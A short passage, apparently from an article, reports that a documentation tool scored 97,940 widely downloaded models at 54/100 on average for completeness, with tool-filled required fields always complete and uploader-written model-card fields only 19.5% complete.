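The public records are more useful as a warning about which fields people leave blank. Erfan and colleagues ran a documentation tool on the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, and the average completeness score was 54 out of 100. The required fields, such as the serial number and format version, were complete for every model, probably because the tool can fill them in itself. The model-card fields, such as limitations and training data, depend on what the uploader wrote and were 19.5% complete.
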